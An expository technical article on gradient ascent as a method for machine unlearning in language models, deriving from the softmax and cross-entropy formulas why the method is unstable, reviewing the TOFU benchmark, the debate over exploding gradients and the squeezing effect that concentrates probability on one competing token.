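# Gradient ascent for machine unlearning, and why it is unstable under cross-entropy loss

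## What unlearning asks for, and the gradient ascent method

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. The demand for unlearning in language models comes mainly from privacy and copyright concerns, because these models memorise parts of their training text and can reproduce them. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 lawsuit over the South Korean chatbot Iruda, which had generated real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased. An operator can't delete text from a network's weights as they would delete a record from a database, because the weights don't store each text separately. Retraining the model without that text costs too much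 to do for every request.

Gradient ascent is the simplest alternative that needs little compute. The operator runs the ordinary training procedure on the unwanted text but flips the sign of each update, so the model gets worse at predicting that text. This requires changing one sign in the training code and takes about as much compute as light fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small dataset). The method is unstable, in large part because cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on, has no upper limit.

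### Logits, cross-entropy and a training step

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. At every position it computes a raw score, the logit, for each token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, write it in the standard form, where z(v) is the logit of token v:

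```
p(v) = exp(z(v)) / [sum of exp(z(u)) over every token u in the vocabulary]
```

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all three doesn't change the probabilities. Because each exponential is divided by the same sum, the probabilities always add up to 1, and lowering one token's probability raises that of at least one other.

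At each position in a training text, the token that comes next is the target token, and every other token in the vocabulary is a competitor token. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target token, averaged over the tokens of the text. For a single token, a target probability of 0.67 gives a loss of 0.41, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and one in a million gives 13.8. The average loss is zero only when the model gives every target token a probability of 1.

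Training lowers this number in small steps. For a batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, give the plain version of the step, in which θ stands for the weights, L for the loss on the batch and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step's length:

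```
θ ← θ − η · gradient of L at θ
```

The optimisers that practitioners use on language models, AdamW for instance, rescale the gradient before they apply it, but they too aim downhill.

### Matching and suppressing

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) follows the usual statement of the unlearning problem, which splits the training data into two sets. The forget set holds the examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set holds the examples whose influence should stay. In practice, researchers often work with a sample of the retain set or a stand-in for it. The goal is for the unlearned model to behave like the retrained model, which is a model trained from scratch without the forget set.

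Two training runs on identical data end in different weights, so Thudi and colleagues define exact unlearning as producing models with the same distribution as retraining would. This requirement can apply to the weights or only to the outputs. The output version is weaker, because reordering a network's units changes its weights but not its outputs. Methods that aim only to approximate the result of retraining, with less computation, are called approximate unlearning, and gradient ascent is one of them.

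Some researchers use "unlearning" for a different goal. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) want to stop a model from giving harmful answers, and they ask that its output deviate from the unwanted text "as much as possible". They say that this differs from matching a retrained model, and they count nonsense in reply to a harmful question as success. Their forget examples need not come from the model's training data, in which case there is no retrained model to match.

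The difference between matching a retrained network and suppressing the removed data is easy to measure in image classifiers. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) reports results for networks retrained without a hundred of the images in one class. The retrained network misclassified 15.3 per cent of the missing images on a dataset of celebrity faces, and 19.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It got the rest right because it had learned the class from other pictures. A network that got all hundred wrong would be further from the retrained one, and its odd behaviour could reveal which images somebody had tried to remove. When the experimenters removed an entire class, the retrained network's error on it was 100 per cent, so the two aims coincide in that case, at least on that measure.

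Text is nearly always like the case of the hundred images. One benchmark described below includes the sentence "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model that had never been trained on text about this invented author would still give "of" a high probability after "the genre", and "Historical" a fairly high one after "of". Matching means leaving the probabilities about where that model would put them, whereas suppression drives them all towards zero, even for words that are predictable from grammar alone. The gradient ascent objective expresses suppression, but researchers mostly grade the method on matching, and this mismatch contributes a good deal to its poor record.

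### The objective, the loop and the sign

Write x for a prompt or the preceding text, y for the text to forget, and p(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to y after x. Because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, log p(y|x) is a sum of one term per token. Gradient ascent then amounts to this:

```
minimise over θ:   the mean of log p(y|x) over the forget set
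```

A log-probability is zero at certainty and falls without limit as the probability shrinks, so the objective has no lowest value. The corresponding update is the training step with a plus sign, and the whole algorithm, much as *UNO* (2025) sets it out, fits in a few lines:

```
given: trained weights θ, forget set, learning rate η, batch size B, number of steps K
repeat K times:
    draw B examples from the forget set
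    g ← average gradient of the cross-entropy loss on those examples
    θ ← θ + η · g
return θ
```

This loop never uses the retain set. Gu, Sultana and colleagues (2024) object to this in *Second-Order Information Matters*. They argue that because ascent ignores the rest of the training data, the operator can't control how much of the knowledge from that data survives. The loop also doesn't test whether the model has forgotten enough, and stops after a preset number of steps, K.

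Papers write gradient ascent differently, but only in their choice of signs. Jang and colleagues describe their method as negating the training objective, but print the un-negated loss and say to maximise it. Cha and colleagues point out that this is the same as minimising negative cross-entropy. Yao and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. Their introductory formula adds the gradient of the loss, while their own method negates the loss and then subtracts the gradient of that negated loss. The two minus signs cancel, so the weights move the same way. It is safest to use "loss" only for the cross-entropy itself, which ascent raises. A falling curve labelled "GA loss" in a plot shows the cross-entropy going up.

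Jang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues sum the loss over the tokens of a passage, whereas others average it. Under the plain update, summing makes the weight change for a 200-token passage 200 times as large as averaging does, so learning rates do not transfer directly between papers. An optimiser like AdamW, which rescales gradients, removes much of this discrepancy. Yao and colleagues also found ascent much more effective when they computed the loss only on the answer, excluding the prompt.

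### From image classifiers to language models

The idea is that descent on the forget set helped put the unwanted text into the weights, so ascent on the same text should take it out. Zhang and colleagues describe this as approximately "reverting" the earlier optimisation, and Yao and colleagues use nearly the same words. The intuition that opposite steps cancel holds only under conditions that large networks do not generally meet.

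In 2021 Graves and colleagues proposed amnesiac unlearning, which literally undoes training updates. The operator logs every weight update during training and, when a deletion request arrives, subtracts the relevant ones from the final weights. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) gives the formula, which removes the update of every batch that contained at least one example from the forget set, and so also removes what the other examples in those batches contributed. Nobody keeps such a log for an ordinary language model, so gradient ascent replaces the stored updates with new gradients computed at the final weights.

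Ascent was already a baseline in image classification by then. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* tested it in 2019 as "Negative Gradient", meant to damage the features a network uses to recognise the forget set. It drove the error on a removed class to 100 per cent, but the error on the hundred single images stayed at zero. Later work in vision shortened the name to NegGrad and added safeguards. The version in *Deep Unlearning* (2023) caps the size of the gradient, checks accuracy on the forget set every 100 steps, and stops once that accuracy falls below 10 per cent, with the stated aim of protecting the retained examples. The name is not used consistently, however. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses "NegGrad" for ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary descent on the retain set, a different method that the language-model literature usually calls gradient difference.

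Jang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to language models in 2022, and believed they were the first to make one unlearn specific token sequences. Earlier work had tried to make a classifier forget one class out of perhaps ten, while they wanted a model to forget a particular sequence of tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of about 50,000. They reported that a few ascent updates did this with little or no loss of general ability in larger models.

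A year later, Yao and colleagues extended the method to harmful answers, copyrighted text and false statements. They liked ascent because it needs only examples of what the model should not write, which are cheaper to collect than good answers written by people. They knew it was considered a coarse tool, but argued that a large language model has enough capacity to tolerate an operation that would wreck a small classifier. That was a reasonable guess, but later evidence has counted against it.

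The method is still used, mostly as a baseline. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) describes it as widely used, and *The Unseen Threat* (2026) runs Jang and colleagues' code as one of its baselines, again on image classifiers.

### The TOFU benchmark

It is hard to check whether a model matches a retrained one when retraining is too expensive. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) by having GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictional authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each. The profiles in a trial batch of 50 were too similar, with most birth years in the 1970s and book titles that often used the words "echoes" and "whispers", so they fixed attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance. Since no real text mentions these people, a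 model can have learned about them only from the benchmark.

The procedure starts by fine-tuning a language model on all 4,000 pairs, computing the loss on the answer tokens only. In the three tasks, the model must forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data, which is 2, 10 or 20 authors. For comparison, the experimenters fine-tune another copy of the base model on the remaining authors only. This copy serves as the retrained model, which is feasible to produce because "from scratch" here means from the same pretrained base. The benchmark also requires that computation grow at most linearly with the size of the forget set. The original baselines make five passes over the forget set in batches of 32, which takes ten updates or fewer for the smallest task and a little over 60 for the largest.

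Two scores sum up the result. Model utility covers what the model should still know. It draws on questions about the retained invented authors, about real authors and about general world facts, and applies three measures to each group:

- the probability of the right answer, adjusted for length on the invented authors and taken relative to wrong options on the other two groups;
- ROUGE, which measures how far the generated answer overlaps with the reference;
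- a score based on the truth ratio, explained below.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so a single score near zero makes it low even if the others are high. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary mean of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of the retrained model. For each question about a forgotten author, the truth ratio divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one, each adjusted for length. For example, one wrong answer gives Carmen Montenegro's primary genre as Romance. A model that has learned the fact favours the right answer, so its ratio is low. The test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two models' ratios. If the p-value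 is above the conventional threshold of 0.05, the test finds no significant difference between the models, and the unlearning counts as a success. For a Llama-2-7B model trained on all the data, Maini and colleagues found a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10 per cent task before any unlearning.

A p-value is an awkward score for unlearning because failing to detect a difference does not prove that there is none. Scores from different tasks are also not comparable, since the statistical test detects a given difference more easily with the 400 questions of the largest task than with the 40 of the smallest. TOFU still became the standard benchmark. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models, and *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) keeps its original three splits and two models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5,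 both from 2023.

Forget quality penalises errors in both directions, which matters for gradient ascent. A model fails the test if it still favours the right answers or if its truth ratios have moved past those of the retrained model.

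## What ascent does to the probability of one target token

The cross-entropy loss depends on a network's weights only through the logits, so the instability of gradient ascent is easiest to see in the logits. At a given position in the forget set, the model assigns the target token a probability p. Each ascent step pushes that token's logit down by an amount that depends on p.

### The gradient at the logits

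The softmax formula turns the log-probability of the target token y into a difference of two terms:

```
log p = z(y) − log [sum of exp(z(u)) over every token u in the vocabulary]
```

Raising z(y) slightly raises the first term by the same amount. It also raises the second term, at a rate of exp(z(y)) divided by the sum, which is p itself. Raising the logit of a competitor token v leaves the first term alone and raises the second at a rate equal to that competitor's probability. This gives the derivatives that Cha and colleagues use in their analysis of ascent:

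```
d log p / d z(y) = 1 − p
d log p / d z(v) = −p(v)        for each competitor v
```

Ascent minimises log p, so it lowers the target logit in proportion to 1 − p and raises each competitor's logit in proportion to p(v). Suppose the target is the first token in the toy vocabulary with logits 2, 1 and 0. Its probability is 0.67, so a step of size 1 taken directly on the logits lowers its logit by 0.33 and raises the other two by 0.24 and 0.09. The new logits are 1.67, 1.24 and 0.09, and the target's probability drops to 0.54.

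The factor 1 − p measures how strongly ascent pushes on the target token. It is only 0.01 for a memorised token with p = 0.99, but rises to 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.999999 at p = 0.000001.

In ordinary training, descent raises the target logit in proportion to the same factor, 1 − p, so the gradient on that logit shrinks as the model learns the token and p approaches 1. Ascent starts with p near 1 and a gradient close to zero, and the gradient grows in size as the model forgets the token. By the time p has fallen to 0.01, the gradient is at 99 per cent of its maximum size, and it barely changes as p falls further. Yang (2025) argues in *CE-U* that a token the model predicts confidently should get a strong correction and a forgotten one very little, whereas ascent does the reverse.

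At first the logit moves slowly, and the probability moves more slowly still because, near certainty, even a large change in the gap between logits barely affects it. With a single competing token, halving the gap from 9.2 to 4.6 lowers p only from 0.9999 to 0.99. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) gives this as a reason not to penalise the probability directly.

### A two-token example

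The smallest possible case, a vocabulary containing only the target and one competitor, shows the timing. The derivation below follows from the formulas above and is not a published result. Ascent updates the two logits directly, rather than through a network's weights, in steps small enough to treat time as continuous. One unit of time is a series of steps whose learning rates add up to 1.

Let g be the gap between the two logits, target minus competitor, so that p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)). The competitor's probability is 1 − p. The target logit therefore falls at a rate of 1 − p while the competitor's logit rises at the same rate, and the gap shrinks twice as fast as either logit moves:

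```
dg/dt = −2(1 − p) = −2 / (1 + e^g)

(1 + e^g) · dg/dt = −2
```

The left side of the second line is the rate of change of g + e^g, so g + e^g falls by exactly 2 per unit of time under ascent.

At p = 0.99, the gap g is 4.6 and e^g is 99, so their sum is 103.6. At p = 0.5, the gap is zero and the sum is 1. The sum therefore falls by 102.6 as p drops from 0.99 to 0.5, which takes 51.3 units of time. Dropping from 0.5 to 0.01, where the sum is −4.6, takes only 2.8 more units.

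| Time | p | Push (1 − p) | Loss (−log p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 46.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 51.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 52.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 54.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 58.7 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 | 13.8 |
| 102.6 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1.00 | 101.6 |

A starting probability of 0.99 is realistic for TOFU. After a first pass with a learning rate so low that the model had hardly changed, Yang measured a length-adjusted probability of 0.99 on the answers that Llama-2-7B was supposed to forget. For the smaller Phi model, the probability was 0.92.

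While the gap is positive, nearly all of the sum is e^g, and reducing that term takes up most of the waiting time. Once the gap is well below zero, e^g is negligible and g falls by 2 per unit. The loss then rises by 2 per unit, and p shrinks by a factor of about 7.4 per unit. Zhang and colleagues describe the same behaviour in general terms, saying that a model can diverge under ascent as fast as linearly in the number of steps, because each step can move the output by a constant amount.

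Suppose ordinary training had taken this token from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99. Under descent, g + e^g rises by 2 per unit of time, so training also took 51.3 units. Ascent passes through the same values in reverse order and at the same speeds, so it retraces descent exactly until it reaches the point where training started. In this simple setting, ascent does revert the earlier optimisation up to that point.

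The gradient depends only on the current logits, not on where training began. When p gets back to 0.5, the gap is shrinking at a rate of 1 and speeding up. If the operator runs ascent for as long again, p falls to about 10⁻⁴⁴, far below any value it had during training.

A sensible stopping point for each token is the probability that the retrained model would give it. That might be 0.9 for a predictable word and 0.01 for an invented author's birthplace. In the example, the probability falls to 0.9 at time 46.2 and to 0.01 at time 54.1, so the plausible stopping points all fall within about 8 units of time, after a wait of 46. An operator who fixes the number of steps in advance has to stop within that window without knowing where it lies.

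Tokens that start from different probabilities also reach the window at different times. A token that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.5 after 5.1 units, while one that starts at 0.999 takes about 502. A token that starts at 0.99 reaches 0.5 at time 51.3, when the 0.9 token is already near 10⁻⁴⁰, so no single stopping time suits both. Cha and colleagues raise the same problem for whole passages, which need different numbers of updates but all get the same number under ascent. They blame the extra updates for some of the damage to the model's ability to write.

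### From two logits to a real model

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of competing tokens. The same algebra still works if g stands for the log-odds of the target, log(p / (1 − p)), but the rate of 2 becomes a number between 1 and 2. It is 2 when a single competitor holds all the remaining probability and close to 1 when very many share it evenly, so the times in the table at most double. Rates near 2 may be more typical late in the process. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that after gradient ascent and related methods, models' predictions for the first token had very high scores concentrated on a few tokens.

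The optimiser has a larger effect. AdamW divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a steady gradient of 0.01 and a steady gradient of 1 produce steps of about the same length. If AdamW updated the two logits directly, the gap between them would shrink at a nearly constant rate. The slow start would disappear, because the target token's probability would take no longer to fall from 0.99 to 0.5 than from 0.5 to 0.01.

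In a network, however, AdamW rescales each weight's gradient only after summing the contributions of all the tokens in the batch, so it can't correct the imbalance between tokens. If one target token in a batch has probability 0.99 and another has 0.01, the second still gets 99 times the push of the first. The batch's update therefore goes mainly towards suppressing tokens that are already improbable. AdamW also doesn't shrink the steps as a target token's probability approaches zero, because the push stays near 1 and keeps producing steps of full length.

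Limited numerical precision does not usually stop ascent from lowering log p. A probability of 10⁻⁴⁴ is close to the smallest number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent. But training software normally computes log p directly from the logits, as the difference of the two terms given earlier, so it does not take the logarithm of a tiny number. Even if p rounds to zero, 1 − p rounds to 1, and ascent keeps pushing the target token's logit down.

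Token probabilities in real models can be similarly extreme. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites a perplexity on the order of 10⁷¹ for the language model OPT-2.7B after plain ascent on a Harry Potter benchmark. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, so this corresponds to an average loss of about 163 and a typical token probability of 10⁻⁷¹. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), Yin, Liu and colleagues tested fourteen unlearning methods less drastic than plain ascent on three sizes of Llama 3 model. The least probable target token in each resulting model still had a probability between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³².

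### Do the gradients explode?

Papers disagree about what happens to the gradient as p falls. Some say that it explodes. *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (2024), which deals with removing one participant's data from a jointly trained model, concludes that the gradient computed on that data must explode because the derivative of −log p with respect to p is −1/p, which grows without limit in magnitude as p approaches zero.

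*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* reaches a similar conclusion from the gradient with respect to the weights, which for each token is:

```
gradient of log p = (1/p) × gradient of p
```

The paper calls the factor 1/p "inverse confidence". It argues that this factor makes ascent concentrate on tokens the model has already unlearned, and that even a slightly harmful gradient of p becomes extreme when multiplied by 1/p. It considers this the main cause of the damage that ascent does to the rest of the model. Yang also describes "exploding gradients" at low confidence but gives no 1/p argument, and the formula in that paper, 1 − p, never exceeds 1.

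Yin and colleagues take the opposite view, describing the forgetting gradient as bounded but non-vanishing.

At the logits, Yin and colleagues are right. The slope of the loss with respect to p does explode, but no optimiser adjusts p directly. It adjusts weights, the weights determine the logits, and softmax turns the logits into p. When the target logit changes, p responds at a rate of p(1 − p), which becomes tiny as p does. The chain rule multiplies the two slopes, and the p in the second cancels the 1/p in the first:

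```
(1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p
```

| p | 1/p | Response of p to its logit, p(1 − p) | Product (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1.00 |

As the target token's probability p falls from 0.01 to 10⁻⁶, 1/p grows 10,000-fold, but the size of the gradient with respect to the token's logit grows by only about 1 per cent.

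The gradient of p contains a factor of p, so it shrinks at the same rate as 1/p grows. The formula in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* is a correct identity, but the paper's argument treats the gradient of p as if its size stayed fixed. The paper is still right that ascent favours tokens the model has already unlearned over those it still remembers. This preference comes from the factor 1 − p and levels off as p falls, so a token with probability one in a million gets almost the same push as a token at one in a hundred.

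The competitors' logits do not change this. The full logit gradient has the entry 1 − p for the target and −p(v) for each competitor v. Its length is greatest when one competitor holds all the remaining probability, and is then at most √2, or about 1.41. Yin and colleagues use this limit to show that, for one token, the length of the gradient with respect to the weights is at most √2 times the size of the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each logit with respect to each weight.

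The Jacobian itself has no such bound. *H2DF* (2026), which proposes a different forgetting loss, notes that bounding the coefficient in front of the Jacobian does not bound the Jacobian. For example, a very small network might have a logit gap that is the product of two weights, g = a × b. The derivative of g with respect to a is b, so the gradient on a is the push multiplied by b. The push never exceeds 1, but if ascent makes b large, the gradient on a becomes large too. In a deep network, the gradient reaching an early layer has passed through every later layer's weights in the same way.

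*Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that ascent on cross-entropy can make both the weights and the gradients grow without bound in multilayer perceptrons, networks made of plain feedforward layers. This is compatible with Yin and colleagues' bound because gradients inside the network can explode while the gradient at the logits stays below 1.41. The cause is then growing weights, not the 1/p in the derivative of the logarithm.

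The measurements in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* fit this account better than they fit the paper's own explanation. The paper reports a run of about 60 ascent steps on Llama-2-7B, using the TOFU task that removes 5 per cent of the data. At each step it gives the G-effect, the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning objective with the gradient of the loss on a chosen dataset. When that dataset is the forget set and the loss is cross-entropy, the two gradients are exact opposites, so the G-effect is minus the squared length of the forget-set gradient. It fell from about zero to −3.5 × 10⁵, with the most extreme values between steps 20 and 40, and then returned towards zero except in the output layer.

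For memorised text, p is close to 1, so 1 − p predicts a start near zero. As p falls from 0.99 to nearly zero, the logit gradient becomes about 100 times as long, and its squared length grows by a factor of about 10,000. Much of the apparent explosion could therefore come from 1 − p rising from its small initial value. These figures cannot show how much growth in the Jacobian contributed.

The later decline is harder to reconcile with inverse confidence. The paper warns that the small late values don't mean the model is relearning the text, and if p stayed tiny, 1/p stayed enormous. The paper attributes the decline to the objective reaching "its empirical convergence stage", but log p has no minimum, and Yin and colleagues point out that plain ascent has no stationary point, where the gradient would be zero. More likely, changes to most of the weights had stopped affecting the logits, or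 the gradients of different examples had begun to cancel. The exception fits this account too. The output layer turns the network's last internal vector into logits, so its gradient for each token is the logit gradient multiplied by that vector. For a single token, the output layer's gradient can't fade unless the vector shrinks.

One step of ascent can change the logits a lot even though the logit gradient is bounded, because the change also depends on the learning rate and the Jacobian. Yin and colleagues ran ascent, with one example per step, on a small Llama model that another method had already unlearned. The loss on the retain set, which ascent wasn't targeting, rose into the hundreds within roughly ten steps.

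Capping the length of the gradient, as *Deep Unlearning* does for image classifiers, limits the growth that comes from large weights, but it would be enough only if 1/p were the cause of the instability. A cap shortens the steps without removing what *H2DF* calls ascent's "persistent scalar incentive" to increase the loss, so p keeps falling, more slowly, for as long as the operator continues. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* instead weights each token's term by a power of its own probability, which makes the push to lower p fade as p falls. The paper likens the effect to early stopping, as one would expect if the instability comes from a push that never fades.

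## Where the removed probability goes

Gradient ascent moves probability from the target token to the other tokens. Those that are already more probable gain more, which widens the differences between them.

### How competitors pull apart

By the derivatives given earlier, an ascent step of size s, taken directly on the logits, makes these changes:

```
target y:              z(y) ← z(y) − s · (1 − p)
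each competitor v:     z(v) ← z(v) + s · p(v)
```

The competitors' increases add up to s(1 − p), the size of the target's decrease. A competitor with probability 0.06 gets six times the increase of one with probability 0.01, and a competitor with probability one in a million gets almost no increase.

The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. Subtracting competitor b's update from competitor a's gives:

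```
one step raises log(p_a / p_b) by s · (p_a − p_b)
```

When two competing tokens differ in probability, the more probable one's lead grows, and it grows faster as it gets larger. Only competitors with exactly equal probabilities stay equal. Deleting the target token from the vocabulary and rescaling the rest would instead preserve every ratio between the competitors' probabilities.

Suppose the target has probability 0.90 and three competitors, A, B and C, have 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Applying the update repeatedly with steps of size 1 gives the following probabilities:

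| Steps | Target | A | B | C | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.052 | 0.016 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.112 | 0.028 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.118 | 0.027 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.091 | 0.019 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 0.002 | 0.97 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 45 |
| 15 | 0.000006 | 0.9986 | 0.0012 | 0.0002 | 838 |

A, B and C all gain probability for the first eight steps. On the first step, A gains about two thirds of the probability the target loses, close to its 60 per cent share of the non-target probability. C starts to fall after step 8, and B starts to fall one step later. By step 15, B has about 4 per cent of its initial probability. Deleting the target and rescaling would have given A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

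In the last rows, A also gains probability from B and C. The target's probability is only 0.07 at step 10, but A gains 0.18 over the next five steps, so the other 0.11 comes from B and C.

For small steps, the same algebra gives the point at which a competitor stops gaining. Its log-probability changes by the rise in its own logit minus the probability-weighted average change of all the logits:

```
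change in log p(v) ≈ s · [ p(v) + p(1 − p) − sum of p(c)² over all competitors c ]
```

While the target holds at least half the probability, p(1 − p) is at least as large as the sum of the competitors' squared probabilities, so every competitor gains probability. When p is close to zero, p(1 − p) is negligible, and any competitor whose probability is below the sum of squares loses probability. The leading competitor always gains, because the sum of squares can't exceed its probability.

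### Gradient spread and the squeezing effect

Cha and colleagues call the redistribution "gradient spread". They argue from the derivative that ascent is inefficient in a large vocabulary because it raises the scores of all the other tokens, and they describe it as increasing every token's probability indiscriminately. They do not measure this effect. Their remedy, the inverted hinge loss, is meant to favour the most likely replacement token.

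Ascent raises each competitor's logit in proportion to that competitor's probability, so it is wrong to say the logits rise "indiscriminately". If the 49,990 least likely tokens in a vocabulary hold 0.001 of the probability between them, their logits rise by a total of only 0.001 times the step size. A token's probability can also fall even though its logit rises, as B and C show.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe nearly the opposite outcome, which they call the squeezing effect. They were studying direct preference optimization (DPO), a fine-tuning method that takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. The part of DPO that acts on the rejected answer is a form of gradient ascent. In long DPO runs, the preferred answers also became less likely, and Ren and Sutherland wanted to know where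 the probability had gone.

Their proof covers one ascent step on one example, for a classifier with fixed internal features and a trainable output layer. The logits move exactly as in the four-token example, with s equal to the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector. They prove that the target's probability falls and the leading competitor's rises, whatever the step size. Whether the other classes gain or lose probability depends on the starting distribution. If all classes start equal, the competitors share the gain equally, but if one competitor already has nearly all the probability, every other class loses some.

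They also tested this numerically with 50 classes. When every class started with a probability near 0.02, ascent on one class spread its probability evenly over the other 49. In a second run, the model initially assigned fairly high probability to classes 5 to 11, and ascent on the most probable of them, class 11, moved its probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10. A third run used the same starting weights but applied ascent to a class whose probability was already about 10⁻⁵. The probability of class 11 rose sharply, while that of every other class fell, including 6, 9 and 10. The effect was more obvious with 1,000 classes.

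The third run matters most for unlearning, because ascent puts every target token in that position if it continues long enough. Because the gradient doesn't shrink, each further step mostly moves probability from the less likely alternatives to the most likely one.

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO. At each position in the preferred answers, they recorded the log-probability of whichever token the model ranked first at that point in training. Summed over an answer, these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, while nearly all the other responses they tracked became less likely. This is indirect evidence about plain ascent, because DPO also trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely.

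The derivation supports the squeezing effect, though not from the first step. While the target is still probable and the steps are small, every competitor gains probability, as Cha and colleagues expect. Their description would also hold for a long time if thousands of competitors shared the remaining probability almost evenly, because the gaps p_a − p_b would be tiny. Ren and Sutherland point out that a language model's predictions are rarely that even, because only a few words in a large vocabulary can sensibly come next.

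### What unlearned models write

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, tracked how probability was redistributed during unlearning on the TOFU task that removes 10 per cent of the data. They collected varied answers to the forget-set questions from the original model and sorted them into three bands by likelihood. They then followed each band's log-probability under gradient ascent and under negative preference optimization (NPO), a variant that gives less weight to examples the model has already forgotten.

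With both methods, the most likely fifth of the answers became more likely at first, while the target answers became less likely. The increase lasted under NPO but disappeared under gradient ascent as the model broke down.

A language model acting as judge rated the answers in that top band as the closest in meaning to the originals, so some of the probability goes to paraphrases of what the model should forget. When asked which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, the NPO model still replied, "She mainly writes in English", even though the wording of the memorised answer, a long sentence containing the word "English", had become improbable.

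The later fall under ascent is harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues followed a fixed set of answers drawn from the original model. Their curves show probability leaving those answers but not where it went. The model's output gives a better idea of where. After ascent, when asked about the professions of Takashi Nakamura's parents, a mechanic and a florist, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters only repeated the word "always". Ren and Sutherland had suggested that squeezing could produce this kind of repetition, because a model with sharply peaked predictions falls into repeated phrases more easily.

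However, "always" is not a plausible second choice for the opening of that answer. *Unlearners Can Lie* likewise found that the few tokens with very high scores after ascent were often rare or irrelevant to the question. The single-position calculation explains why one token ends up with nearly all the probability, but it predicts a more sensible token than these.

The likely reason is that different positions share weights. In the output layer, each token has one weight vector that is used at every position in every text. Ascent moves this vector towards the model's internal vector at positions where another token is the target, in proportion to the token's probability there, and away from the internal vector where the token itself is the target. A common word such as "the" is the target at many positions in the forget set, so ascent strongly lowers its score at those positions, even if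 it is the most probable token at others. Ascent almost always raises the score of a word that rarely appears in the forget set. Once such a word is the most probable token at a few positions, its higher probability makes the updates there larger, and these also raise its score at other positions where the internal vector is similar. This explanation follows from the update rule, but neither group tested it.

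A similar feedback occurred with a different method, which trains the model towards a chosen distribution that penalises the unwanted token. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) reports that when this distribution was rebuilt from the model's current predictions during training, the output tended to collapse to the most frequent token. Computing the distribution once, from the original model, kept training stable. Gradient ascent has no such fixed reference, because the current probabilities determine how much each competing token gains on the next step.

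### Why this is not ignorance

A model that had never been trained on the text about Carmen Montenegro would spread its probability over several plausible genres for her. Suppose that in the four-token example the target is "Historical" and competitor A is "Romance". After 15 steps, the model gives "Romance", which is wrong, a probability of 0.9986, higher than the probability it gave "Historical" before unlearning.

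Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. With natural logarithms, it is zero when one token has all the probability and 1.39 when four tokens share it equally. In the example, entropy starts at 0.41 and rises to 1.07 at step 8 as the probability spreads across the tokens. Further ascent then concentrates the probability on one token, and entropy drops to 0.01 by step 15.

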